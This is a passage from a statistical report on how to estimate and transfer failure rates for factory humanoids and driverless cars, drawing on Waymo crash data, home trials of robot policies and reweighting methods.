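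humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* notes that Xiaomi gave no number of parts for the 98% it claimed in July, so nobody outside the company can compute an interval for that rate. If the July test had also contained 142 attempts, with three failures, the interval would run from about 94% to 99.6%. That would be good evidence of improvement since March, but it would not show whether the robot was worse than human workers, who succeed about 99% of the time. Estimating a 98% success rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 attempts.

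For the Kuavo robots at ZhaoFeng, by contrast, sampling error is small. If their 60,000 attempts were independent, a 98% success rate has a margin of error of only about 0.1 percentage points either way, and handling more parts would hardly reduce it. The remaining doubt is about whether the attempts were independent, whether the robots stayed the same, and what the company counted as a success.

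### Rare and serious harm

Researchers studying self-driving cars ran into the limits of clean records before robot makers did. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They treated each mile as an attempt and solved the zero-failure equation for n:

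n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F),

where C is the confidence level and F is the human rate per mile. For 95% confidence, the answer is 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles (calculated from the 4.74 in the table).

Those miles would show only that the rate is below a limit. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures of any kind, from (1.96/0.2)². Kalra and Paddock calculate that this would take 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers. The more reliable the robot, the more attempts the estimate requires. A robot that fails 2% of its attempts will accumulate 96 failures in about 4,800 attempts, while one that fails 0.01% of them will need about 960,000.

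Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles comes from the exact binomial formula. They use the normal approximation only for cases with more than 30 expected failures, where it works reasonably well. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, but this doesn't affect the 275 million miles. The website Driverless Future points out that Kalra and Paddock should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since several people can die in one crash. Its own answer, 291 million miles, is close to theirs.

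Waymo's driverless taxis have now driven almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock asked for. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts their total at 271.3 million miles through the end of June 2026. But Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* says that Waymo still has too few miles to report fatal crashes separately. The 275 million figure is a minimum, which assumes that the cars have no fatal crashes and stay the same throughout.

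Splitting a record by place makes the shortage worse. In Atlanta, Waymo recorded no crashes with serious injuries in 5.4 million miles. Typical human drivers would have had about 1.2 over that distance, according to Waymo. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as those drivers, they would have had about a 30% chance of recording none. Crashes with any injury are common enough to be informative over the same distance. Waymo's cars had 86% fewer of them than the human benchmark, a statistically significant difference.

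### Inferring rare harm from common failures

Atlanta's figures suggest a shortcut: measuring how often common, minor failures happen and inferring the rate of rare, serious ones. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016), a mailing-list reply to the RAND report, the safety engineer Peter Bishop proposes counting crashes. Seat belts and airbags keep many crashes from becoming fatal, and driverless cars will have them too. About a million miles would then be enough, which 100 cars could cover by driving 10,000 miles each.

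The reasoning can be written as a product:

rate of serious harm = rate of minor failures × share of minor failures that turn serious.

A log gives the rate of minor failures, but the share of those that become serious has to come from other records, such as those of human drivers or an older machine. Estimating the rate of serious failures this way works only if that share is the same for the new machine.

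Waymo's record can be used to test whether its cars' injury crashes are serious as often as human drivers' are. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, according to El Español. Over 271.3 million miles, that makes about 182 injury crashes for Waymo and 1,023 for the human benchmark. Clubic reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death, a reduction of 95%, which implies about 3 for Waymo and 58 for the benchmark (all four counts are calculated from the published figures). About one in 18 of the human drivers' injury crashes was therefore serious. If the same share held for Waymo, about 10 of its 182 injury crashes would have been serious. Chance alone would produce a count as low as 3 less than 1% of the time.

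The gap is more likely to come from a difference in the kinds of crash than from how crashes were counted. In the data to March 2026, Waymo had avoided almost all the injury crashes at intersections, so front-to-rear collisions made up nearly half of its remaining injury crashes, compared with about 16% of those expected of human drivers. Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes to allow for unreported ones, and makes no such correction for serious crashes. But removing the correction would increase the serious share among human drivers and widen the gap.

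The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, compared about 50 million Waymo miles with human driving, and its results support the same conclusion. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, while Clubic reports that the study found 81% fewer injury crashes. These figures imply that a Waymo crash was about 40% less likely to injure anyone than a human driver's crash.

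In both comparisons the shortcut would have been too pessimistic. It could as easily be too optimistic for a machine that avoids minor accidents but occasionally makes a terrible mistake. Finding out which way it errs requires data on the rare events. With only three serious crashes, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so even Waymo's ratio is only a rough estimate.

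Factory robots give less reason to expect a stable ratio. A dropped panel and a crushed hand may have unrelated causes. If most injuries happened during successful attempts, engineers could halve the number of dropped panels without changing the injury rate. The ratio would also change if the robot moved out from behind a fence. A better proxy would be an event that has to happen before an injury can, such as a robot moving towards a person until a safety sensor stops it. Even then, the share of such events that end in injury would have to be the same in both places.

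A proxy can also mislead people once they try to improve it. Self-driving car companies in California must report disengagements, in which control passes from the car to a human driver. Zhao and colleagues warn that treating disengagements per mile as a measure of safety is potentially dangerous, partly because it gives companies a reason to reduce disengagements whether or not the cars become safer. As a car improves, its safety driver may also trust it more and become less able to step in when needed. The disengagement rate could then fall while some dangerous situations remain.

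### Failures that come in clusters

All the bounds above assume independent failures, but many robot failures aren't independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review several reasons why software failures cluster. Difficult inputs tend to arrive together, one failure can corrupt the software's internal state and cause another, and the surroundings can become steadily more demanding. In a factory, a camera knocked out of alignment at the start of a shift or a batch of bent panels might cause dozens of failures.

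Survey statisticians have long had a correction for this. Suppose the log consists of shifts with m attempts each, and let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts in the same shift. Clustering multiplies the variance of the estimated failure rate by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent attempts that would carry as much information. If 300 shifts contain 100 attempts each and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. The effective sample size for the 30,000 recorded attempts is then about 5,000.

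An occasional bad shift is enough to produce a correlation of 0.05, and even a correlation that small can matter. In an invented example, a robot fails 1% of attempts in 19 shifts out of 20 and 14% in the twentieth, when its camera is misaligned. That gives a ρ of about 0.05 and an overall failure rate of 1.65%. The correlation increases the margin of error for 30,000 attempts from 0.14 to 0.35 percentage points.

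A factory that wants a better estimate needs more shifts, because making the shifts longer hardly helps. With 300 shifts and a ρ of 0.05, the effective sample size cannot exceed 300/0.05, or 6,000, however many attempts each shift contains.

Clustering inflates the variance less when its cause passes quickly. Salako and Zhao use a model in which the chance of failure depends on whether the previous attempt failed. Suppose a robot fails 2% of attempts overall but 30% of those that follow a failure, perhaps because the dropped part is in its way (invented figures). In a long record, this dependence inflates the variance by a factor of only about 1.8, because the trouble passes after an attempt or two. A misaligned camera inflates it more because its effect lasts all shift.

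An analyst can avoid choosing a value for ρ by resampling whole shifts. If the log has 300 shifts, she draws 300 from it at random, allowing repeats, and computes the failure rate over all the attempts in them. She repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as her interval. The interval will be wide if failures cluster in a few shifts, because some samples will contain several bad shifts and others none.

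Arkhangelskiy does the same with whole episodes in his benchmark. Placements within an episode share a starting layout, visual conditions and the state of the policy, so resampling them one by one gives intervals that are too narrow. The method needs a log that identifies the shift or episode of each attempt, and a reasonable number of shifts. It is useless for a record without failures, because every resample has a failure rate of zero.

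It is harder to tell whether failures cluster when the record contains none. Salako and Zhao find that assuming independence sometimes makes reliability claims too optimistic and sometimes does no harm, depending on the assessor's prior beliefs and the test results. In some of their scenarios, a record without failures justifies less confidence than one with a few. This can happen because a long run of successes could come from a reliable system or from one whose successes and failures both come in long streaks, whereas a few isolated failures are evidence against such streaks.

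### Differences between robots and faults they share

Attempts by the same robot also form a cluster. If the ZhaoFeng record covers 15 robots with 4,000 parts each, and the correlation between attempts by the same robot is only 0.01 (an invented value), the design effect is about 41. The 60,000 attempts then provide as much information as about 1,460 independent ones, and the margin of error rises from 0.1 to about 0.7 percentage points. The workshop doesn't need this correction if it only wants to know how those 15 robots performed at their own stations, because the differences between them don't add to its uncertainty. A customer buying a sixteenth robot does need it, because that robot could be one of the worse ones.

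Adding robots reduces that uncertainty, but much less for faults that all the robots share. The robots in a fleet usually run the same policy, so if it makes errors with reflective metal, those errors will affect every robot. If an overnight update introduces an error, a hundred robots may fail the next morning. For estimating how often updates go wrong, those hundred failures count as one observation, as would a month without failures across all hundred robots after the update.

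Shared faults matter most where the plan relies on spare robots. Reliability engineers often describe them with a beta factor, the fraction of a machine's failures that affect the whole group at once. In a hypothetical example, each of three robots fails once in 1,000 hours and takes 10 hours to repair. If their faults were independent, each would be down about 1% of the time, and all three together for about one hour in a million. With a beta factor of 5%, a shared fault would stop all three about once in 20,000 hours, or every 2.3 years of continuous operation. Figure's livestream had other robots ready to take over, which protects against a broken wrist but not against an error in the software they all run.

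A record of individual breakdowns may contain no shared failures. In 1,250 hours at that station, the chance of seeing one or more would be about 6%. The beta factor therefore has to come from longer experience or from an analysis of what the robots have in common, such as their policy, network connection, power supply and maintenance crew.

### A robot that changes during the record

The constant-rate model treats 1,000 hours on one robot as equivalent to 67 hours on each of 15, which may be reasonable for random faults but not for wear. Suppose the chance that a wrist cable fails by hour t is 1 − exp(−(t/2,000)³), a common form for parts that wear out (the numbers are invented). One robot running for 1,000 hours would then have about a 12% chance of a cable failure, while 15 robots running for 67 hours each would have about a 0.06% chance of any cable failure among them. Both records would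 probably show no failures, so the rule of three would give them the same bound, and neither would show that most cables fail before hour 2,000.

Other changes lower the failure rate. Engineers retrain the policy, replace weak parts and adjust the gripper, while staff learn how to present parts and when to clean a camera. However, Owens and de Weck note that a design change made to remove one kind of failure may introduce new and unknown ones.

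If the robot is improving, its average failure rate is hard to interpret. A log containing equal numbers of attempts by the March and July versions of Xiaomi's robot would give an average success rate of 94.1%. Xiaomi did not report that figure for either version, and if some intermediate version reached it, the factory has since replaced that version. The average would also change with the share of attempts from each version, but that share does not affect how reliable the robot now at the station is.

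Reliability-growth models estimate the current rate from the trend. One of the best known is Crow–AMSAA, named after the statistician Larry Crow and the US Army office where he developed it. In this model the expected number of failures by hour t is

N(t) = a × t^b.

If b is 1, the failure rate is constant. If b is below 1, failures are becoming less frequent, and if it is above 1, they are becoming more frequent, as happens when parts wear out. For n failures at times t₁, t₂ and so on, in a record that ends at hour T, the standard estimate of b is n divided by the sum of ln(T/tᵢ). The failure rate at the end of the record is b times the average rate, n/T.

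Suppose a robot needs 50 interventions in 1,250 hours and b is 0.5 (invented figures). On average, it needs one every 25 hours. But about 14 of the interventions fall in the first 100 hours and only about 2 in the last 100. By the end, the rate is one every 50 hours. The robot's actual rate equals the average only at about hour 312, when it needed interventions twice as often as it does now.

Growth models have a mixed record as forecasts. Zhao and colleagues fitted eight of them, including the Duane model on which Crow–AMSAA is based, to 528 disengagements that Waymo reported over 51 months of testing. Waymo published only monthly totals, so the researchers assigned each disengagement a random time within its month. Their models' predictions differed, and most were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. After the researchers recalibrated each model using its past errors, most of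 the models predicted a median distance to the next disengagement of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

Zhao and colleagues consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but unsuitable for deciding whether a system meets a demanding safety requirement. The models fit a smooth curve to software that changes in steps. The latest update may have greatly increased the failure rate, and the forecast wouldn't reflect this until the next failure. Even if a model predicted the effects of earlier updates well, it can't provide high confidence about the newest one.

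The failure rate can also fall partly because the site improved. If interventions became rarer because staff learned to straighten the racks, b would be below 1 even if the robot had not changed. To separate the site's improvement from the robot's, an evaluator needs the dates of software and hardware changes, and preferably records from a second site where the staff are new and the robot runs the same policy.

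The most cautious approach is to count only the attempts or hours since the last significant change. If, hypothetically, Figure 02 had received its final update after 1,000 of its 1,250 hours and had no serious event since, the bound for the final version would be 3/250, or one event in 83 hours instead of one in 417. This approach wastes evidence if the update changed very little. Including the earlier hours requires some reason, beyond the failure count, to believe that the update did no harm.

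## How failure rates change with the task, the objects and the place

The bounds so far apply to R(P), the failure rate in the job where the robot built up its record. A factory that wants to give the robot a different job also needs to know how much the new conditions would change that rate. Someone has to measure this by testing the robot, or a similar one, in conditions that differ from the familiar ones in a known way.

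Robot makers and researchers have run such tests mainly in homes, laboratories and simulations. The robots fail far more often than a factory would accept, so the results are more useful for learning which changes matter than for predicting any factory's failure rate.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In the largest of these tests, in September 2026, Figure AI tried out a new policy, Helix 2.5, in the San Francisco Bay Area. Adcock (2026) wrote on X that the company rented 30 homes and did no new training for them. Its humanoid robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. They completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a Chinese news report.

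Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole job without a human intervening for safety. To tidy a living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, taking at most a minute per toy. It had three minutes to fold a towel so that the four corners met to within an inch. When making a bed, it had to bring the pillows and both corners of the duvet into the top third of the bed and leave the cover smooth. Figure set these rules before the test began and used one fixed version of the policy for each job in all 30 homes.

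This strict rule partly explains why 56% looks so poor compared with the factory records. The 56% is an average for all three jobs, but suppose the robot tidied that share of living rooms, with 14 toys in each, and its failures on different toys were independent. It would then have dealt correctly with about 96% of the toys. Even a robot that succeeded with 99% of toys would leave about one room in eight unfinished.

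Figure tested the robot in unfamiliar homes on three jobs it had already trained it to do in other places, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The toys, towels and bedding were also new to the robot, and Figure had an AI model and human reviewers check that none of them appeared in the training data for the jobs. The test therefore measured performance with new places and new objects, and provides no evidence about other chores.

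Figure pretrained Helix 2.5 on Index, the company's large collection of videos of people's everyday behaviour, before training it on the three jobs. A version without this pretraining completed 9% of trials, or 8.3% according to Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. Figure kept the other training data and the scoring the same, so the comparison is good evidence that pretraining helped. But it does not measure the effect of moving to an unfamiliar home, which would have required testing Helix 2.5 in familiar homes as well.

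The closest available comparison is with an older policy, Helix 02. 凤凰网 reports that Helix 2.5 in the 30 homes matched the success rate of Helix 02 at a single site where Figure had collected training data, using half as much adaptation data. This is encouraging, but Helix 2.5 is a newer policy with different pretraining, and its improvements may have hidden a drop in success rate from the change of place.

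Infobae lists a 200-hour logistics operation among Helix 02's achievements and notes that the policy relied on data from the places where the robot would later work. Figure's 200-hour livestream is therefore evidence of the policy's reliability at a site for which Figure had prepared it. The livestream did not test how the policy would perform for a customer whose warehouse contributed no training data.

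Figure's 420 trials also provide less information than 420 independent trials would, because they came from only 30 homes. Independent trials would give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. With 14 trials per home and a correlation of 0.1 (an invented value) between trials in the same home, the margin would be about 7 points. Neither margin accounts for the choice of homes, which were all in one region and all rented by the company. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* adds that the results are the company's own and have not been independently peer reviewed.

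### Training in more places

The American company Physical Intelligence tested its policy π0.5, which also competed in PhAIL and Habilis-β, on wheeled robots in three real, unfamiliar homes. The robots tried to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket, ten times per task in each home. The company gave partial credit, so a robot that moved half the dishes scored about 50%. Under that rule, the robot that put away 96% of the toys would score 96%, although it would pass only 56% of Figure's trials.

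Physical Intelligence then tested whether training in more places improves performance in new ones. It trained versions of π0.5 on data from between 3 and 104 places, giving each version the same number of distinct examples so that any improvement would come from variety, not quantity. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) reports that performance in unfamiliar homes rose steadily with the number of places. With about 100 places, performance approached that of a version trained on data from the test homes.

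This measures how much an unfamiliar place hurts performance more directly than Figure's comparison does, because the two versions had similar training apart from the places. For these household tasks, the effect seems to have been small. But 100 places is not a general threshold, because both the version with 104 places and the version trained in the test homes did much worse when the company left out its other data, such as recordings from other robots.

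Two policies can look equally good in a home test of a few dozen trials and still differ by more than a factory could tolerate. A gap of two percentage points would be hard to detect in so few trials, and would make little difference to a robot that often fails anyway. But adding two points to a factory robot's failure rate of 0.3% would raise it to 2.3%, nearly eight times as high.

A deployment record usually lacks the variety that helped π0.5. Months at one station may add thousands of attempts, all in the same place. Retraining the policy on those attempts may improve its performance there without improving it at a new station.

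### New objects and new tasks

Physical Intelligence also measured how often π0.5 succeeded with familiar and unfamiliar kinds of object, and how leaving out part of the training data changed the results. The scores are averages over subtasks.

| Version of π0.5 | Success, familiar | Success, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Full training data | 83% | 94% |
| Without data from the web | 82% | 74% |
| Without earlier data from other robots | 67% | 49% |
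| Without data from stationary robots in many homes | 57% | 31% |

The full version did better with the unfamiliar objects than with the familiar ones, possibly because the unfamiliar ones were easier to pick up. Novelty itself is unlikely to have helped. This kind of comparison needs objects of similar difficulty, but difficulty is hard to judge in advance because people and robots may struggle with different objects.

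In the first two rows, the version without web data was only one point behind the full version with familiar objects, but 20 points behind with unfamiliar ones. Web data had taught the full version to recognise more kinds of object. A factory that used only familiar parts could have run both versions for months and found almost no difference between them, so its records would be a poor guide to which one would cope with a new part.

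Changing the task can reduce a robot's reliability more than changing the home. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues test a later policy from Physical Intelligence in 14 scenarios, set in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data. Each scenario had three to six instructions, such as tidying items away or cleaning up a spill, and the score was the share of instructions the robot followed correctly. π0.7 clearly outperformed the company's earlier policies.

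Across all their experiments, Ai and colleagues report success rates that often exceed 90% for tasks in the training data and range from 60% to 80% for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. The failure rate therefore rises from less than 10% on a typical familiar task to between 20% and 40% on new tasks or combinations, even for a policy built to generalise.

Some new tasks also required human help. π0.7 could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when given only the overall task, but it could do much of the job when a person told it each step, such as opening the air fryer and picking up the potato. Under this report's definitions, each of these instructions is an intervention, because the robot would not have continued correctly without it. The researchers call this process coaching. They later used the coaching sessions to train a second policy to give the instructions, and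 the robot then did about as well without a person as it had with one.

Long practice at one job can even interfere with the next. Ai and colleagues say that if a robot always does the same thing in a given scene, a policy trained on that data often ignores new instructions and repeats the old behaviour. They tested this by reversing a familiar job, asking for dishes to be put in the trash and trash in the dish bin. Earlier policies struggled, while π0.7 did much better, though it needed computer-generated pictures of the intended result for another reversed task, moving food from a microwave back to a fridge. A factory that retrains a policy on months of one job and then changes the job at the same station could face the same problem.

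### Changing one thing at a time

A new home differs from the one before it in furniture, lighting, objects and floor plan all at once. If a robot does worse there, researchers cannot tell from the result alone which difference caused it. They can separate the causes in simulation, where they can change one feature and keep the rest the same.

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested OpenVLA, a publicly available policy, on five simulated tasks. They ran 20 trials of each task with normal camera images and 20 more with a black rectangle covering part of each image. Both sets of trials started from matching arrangements of objects and used the same instructions, physics and rule for success.

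On the same five tasks, OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 trials with normal images and in 83 of 100 with the rectangle. This increase of 40 percentage points is far too large to be chance, but its exact size applies only to those tasks and a rectangle of that size. A dirty lens or a cable hanging in front of a camera might raise the failure rate by more or less.

Mahato and Ren also changed the colours of the images and report no failures in 100 trials. This is hard to believe, because the same policy failed 43 times with normal colours. A recording error is more likely than a benefit from the altered colours, so the result is not good evidence that colour changes are harmless.

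Nevertheless, a robot can often cope with an unfamiliar scene. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of detecting failures as they develop. The tests included LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that varies seven features, including camera viewpoint and object layout, and real tasks with fruit or a pan added to the background. Two methods that raised an alarm whenever the robot's observations looked unfamiliar gave false alarms in 42% and 46% of successful runs (calculated from the published rates).

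A better method estimated how uncertain the policy was about what to do. The researchers trained the policy twice on the same data in a different order, then measured how much the two slightly different copies disagreed about the next movement. Only 19% of successful runs set off a false alarm. A new site's unfamiliar appearance is therefore weak evidence that the robot will fail there, and a familiar appearance may also be weak evidence that it will succeed.

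### Three kinds of shift

Conditions can change in three ways under the formula for R(Q), and each requires different evidence. For example, a robot might have sorted packages at one depot, 95% of them boxes and 5% soft bags, and be about to move to another depot.

The simplest change is in the mix of packages. At the new depot half the packages are bags, but the robot handles bags and boxes as well as before. The log already contains a failure rate for bags, although it is based on fewer attempts, so only the weights P(c) have to change. Staff at the new depot can count the packages before the robot arrives and reweight the old failure rates to match.

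The new depot may also ship cardboard tubes, which roll. Tubes are a new condition, so counting them would not show how often the robot fails on them. Somebody has to test the robot on tubes or justify a prediction from other objects. Figure's 30 homes, with their unfamiliar beds and towels, were also new conditions.

A policy may have been trained on conditions that don't appear in the robot's deployment record. If tubes were common in the training data, for example, the robot might handle them well even though its log has no evidence of it. But it can be hard to establish what the training covered. Ai and colleagues say they cannot definitively identify which tasks are new to π0.7, because a similar skill may appear in the training data under another label or as part of another job. So even if a supplier says a task is "covered by training", the failure rate on that task is still unmeasured.

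Finally, a hidden change occurs when f(c) differs although c looks the same in the log. The new depot might handle the same boxes, but on a smoother conveyor where they slide as the robot lets go. If the log records only the type and position of each package, the attempts at the two depots will look identical. OpenVLA's results would show a hidden change in a log that recorded the task and the objects but not the camera images. So would GR00T's results in PhAIL before and after Arkhangelskiy moved the camera and the bin.

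Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* notes that the Figure 02 pilot at BMW's plant came with extra safety barriers and better 5G coverage. If the robot's work depended on that network, the robot could fail more often at a plant with the same panels and racks but a weaker signal.

Which category a change falls into depends on what the log records. If the depot logged how smooth the conveyor was, the hidden change would count as a new condition, or as a change of proportions if the robot had already worked on both surfaces.

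A depot can look for a hidden change by having the robot repeat familiar work at the new site. Sixty successes in a row would rule out a failure rate above about 5%, with 95% confidence, but smaller changes that still matter could go undetected. A robot whose failure rate had risen from 0.2% to 2% would have about a 30% chance of succeeding in all 60 attempts.

### Errors that create new conditions

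A robot's own movements create some of the conditions it faces. In Mahato and Ren's experiment, matching trials began with identical arrangements but later diverged because the black rectangle changed the policy's movements. Each movement changed the scene, which affected the next movement. Agia lists these compounding errors, along with distribution shift, among the problems that undermine learned policies in deployment.

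A robot's own errors can put it in conditions that its training did not cover, even when the station has not changed. Suppose a robot learns a task by imitating people who always gripped a panel in the middle. If the robot grips the panel slightly to one side, the panel tilts. None of the demonstrations shows what to do with a tilted panel, so the robot's next movement is more likely to be wrong and may tilt the panel further.

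A simple model shows why this matters more in long tasks. Suppose a task consists of T small movements, and the policy makes a mistake with probability ε on each one while it is on a familiar path. If it recovers at once from every mistake, it averages εT bad movements per task. If it never recovers, so every movement after the first mistake is also bad, the average is about εT²/2 when εT is small. With 100 movements and one mistake per 1,000 (invented figures), that is 0.1 bad movements with recovery and about 5 without. Doubling the length of the task doubles the first average and nearly quadruples the second.

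Real policies fall between these extremes. Including recoveries in the training data can move a policy towards the better one. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on failed and clumsy attempts as well as good ones, all labelled by quality, and found that data from earlier robots' own attempts improved its performance. Such training exposes a policy to some of the situations that robots get themselves into.

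One failure can also make later failures more likely. In an invented example, a robot makes 100 attempts per shift and fails 1% of them when its station is clear. After a failure, the dropped part stays in the way and raises the failure rate to 20%. If a worker removes the part each time, the robot fails in 1% of attempts. If nobody clears the station until the end of the shift, it fails in about 8%. In a shift of 50 attempts, it would fail in about 5%, because it would make a smaller share of its attempts with a dropped part in the way.

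All three cases have the same robot, policy and parts, but they differ in how long errors remain in the scene, which depends on the staff and the length of the run. This may help explain why policies got worse when Tommoro had them repeat a task.

The source profile P(c) depends partly on the station and partly on the robot's own behavior, including its earlier errors, and the people who tidy up after it. If engineers install a new policy that drops parts in different places, the profile changes even though the job does not. The earlier decomposition used R_new(P), the new robot's failure rate under the old robot's profile, but the new robot might never operate under that exact profile, even if it took over the same station on the same day.

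### Success at one task as evidence about another

The effect of a new task on failure rates is usually harder for a buyer to predict than the effect of new objects or a new place. If a robot loads panels well, its arms, cameras and software work, which is some reason to expect it to sort parts well too, but only testing can establish how strong a reason. Epoch AI, a research organisation, cautions against assuming that a skill transfers unless someone has explicitly shown that it does, because most demonstrations involve robots fine-tuned for specific tasks in specific settings.

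Even if robots that are better at loading also tend to be better at sorting, a robot's failure rates at the two tasks may be very different. If every robot failed ten times as often at sorting as at loading, loading rates would rank the robots perfectly for sorting, but would underestimate their sorting failure rates by a factor of ten. A buyer can use the ranking to choose between two robots, but needs the failure rate to plan how many staff to keep beside one.

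The evidence above gives little support for assuming that failure rates stay the same when conditions change. By Xiaomi's own figures for July 2026, its robot failed five times as often at each of its two newer jobs as at loading nuts. Part of the difference may come from how long its engineers had spent on each job, or from what they counted as success. π0.7 failed at least twice as often on new tasks as it typically did on familiar ones. Rankings can also be unreliable under new conditions. The two best versions of π0.5 performed almost equally well with familiar objects but very differently with unfamiliar ones.

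A policy's uncertainty on a new task may predict its success there better than its record elsewhere does. Römer and colleagues measured how much copies of a policy disagreed at the start of ten long simulated tasks, and compared this with the policy's success rate on each. Tasks with more disagreement had lower success rates. The average strength of this relationship ranged from 0.44 to 0.71 across the three policies, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. The check needs only images of the new task and access to the policy, so a supplier could run it before the robot attempts the task.

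Disagreement still cannot replace trials, because it indicates which tasks are likely to be harder but does not give a failure rate. Römer and colleagues warn that some scenes that look simple are difficult for other reasons, such as complicated contact between objects. Plugging in a cable might be an example, because the camera image can look familiar while the plug is slightly out of line.

None of the tests described here followed a robot from an established factory job to a new one and counted failures at both under the same kind of requirement. Figure and BMW could provide this comparison if they published the failures from both jobs at Spartanburg. They would also need to run Figure 03 at the old loading station for a while, to separate the effect of the new task from that of the new robot.

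## Adjusting a record to a different mix of conditions

When a new job has the same conditions as the old one but in different proportions, a factory can reweight its existing log. It calculates the robot's failure rate in each condition, then averages those rates, weighted by the new job's proportions. This applies the formula for R(Q) with measured failure rates in place of the unknown f(c).

The accuracy of the result depends on three assumptions. The log must record every condition that affects failure, every condition in the new job must occur in the log, and the robot must fail as often in each condition as it did before.

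### Splitting the record and recombining it

Suppose a robot at a depot has picked up 10,000 packages. An attempt fails if the package doesn't end up on the right conveyor. The depot now wants to move the robot to a line with fewer boxes and much more clear plastic, which cameras detect poorly. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Package | Attempts | Failures | Failure rate | Share of record | Share of new job | Weight |
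|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid boxes | 9,000 | 9 | 0.1% | 90% | 40% | 0.44 |
| Soft bags | 950 | 19 | 2% | 9.5% | 40% | 4.2 |
| Clear plastic | 50 | 5 | 10% | 0.5% | 20% | 40 |
| **All packages** | **10,000** | **33** | **0.33%** | **100%** | **100%** | |

The estimate for the new line is

0.40 × 0.1% + 0.40 × 2% + 0.20 × 10% = 2.84%.

This is almost nine times the rate in the record. Clear plastic accounts for 2 of the 2.84 percentage points, although only one package in 200 on the old line was clear plastic.

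### Weighting each attempt

The last column of the table leads to the same answer by another route. Each condition gets an importance weight, which is its share of the new job divided by its share of the record:

w(c) = Q(c) / P(c).

A plastic package has a weight of 40 because plastic is 40 times as common on the new line as in the record. The estimated failure rate on the new line is the sum of the failed attempts' weights divided by the total number of attempts. The nine failures with boxes contribute 4, the 19 with bags 80 and the five with plastic 200, for a total of 284. Dividing by 10,000 attempts again gives 2.84%.

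This form is convenient when the log lists attempts one by one. It also works when the mix of conditions was deliberately unusual. Zhao notes that testers can run failure-prone cases more often than users would meet them and then reweight the outcomes to get an unbiased estimate of the failure probability in use.

Unequal weights make a record less informative, because a few attempts determine most of the answer. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

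(Σw)² / Σw², summed over all attempts.

In the example, the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 98,620, so the effective sample size is about 1,014. The weighting loses about nine-tenths of the record's information.

The true loss is larger still. The formula assumes that outcomes are equally variable in every condition, but here the attempts with the largest weights also have the least predictable outcomes. One can instead add up the sampling variance condition by condition:

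Σ Q(c)² × f(c) × [1 − f(c)] / n(c),

where n(c) is the number of attempts in condition c. This gives a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for the original 0.33%. About 366 attempts drawn at random from the new mix would be as informative as the 10,000 from the old one.

About 96% of that variance comes from the 50 attempts with plastic. With five failures in 50, the exact 95% interval for the failure rate on plastic runs from 3.3% to 21.8%. If the rates for boxes and bags are right, the rate on the new line could be anywhere from 1.5% to 5.2%. Another 10,000 attempts on the old line would only cut the margin from 1.7 percentage points to about 1.2. All these figures assume that attempts are independent, so they would understate the uncertainty if the 50 plastic packages had arrived in one or two batches.

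The loss is smaller when the two mixes are closer. Waymo's driverless record covers 271.3 million miles, including 92.1 million in Phoenix and 8.6 million in Atlanta. For a fleet that drove the same number of miles in each of Waymo's five areas, the effective size of that record would be about 124 million miles (calculated from the mileage in each area).

### How Waymo adjusts its benchmark

Waymo's researchers use reweighting to compare their cars fairly with human drivers. A taxi service doesn't drive in the same places as everyone else, so a county's average crash rate may be the wrong standard for it. In *Dynamic Benchmarks*, Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024) divided three American counties into squares of about 1.27 square kilometres. They calculated the human crash rate in each square, then averaged these rates, weighting each by the miles Waymo's cars had driven there.

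The adjustment raised the human rate in San Francisco from 5.86 to 8.08 police-reported crashes per million miles, an increase of 38%. In the county that includes Phoenix, it raised the rate from 4.31 to 4.91, an increase of 14%. Waymo's cars had driven disproportionately in places where people crash more often, so the unadjusted comparison was biased against Waymo. For fatal crashes in San Francisco, the researchers estimated an increase of 10%, with a 90% interval from a 12% decrease to a 34% increase. There were too few fatal crashes to tell whether the adjustment should raise or lower the rate.

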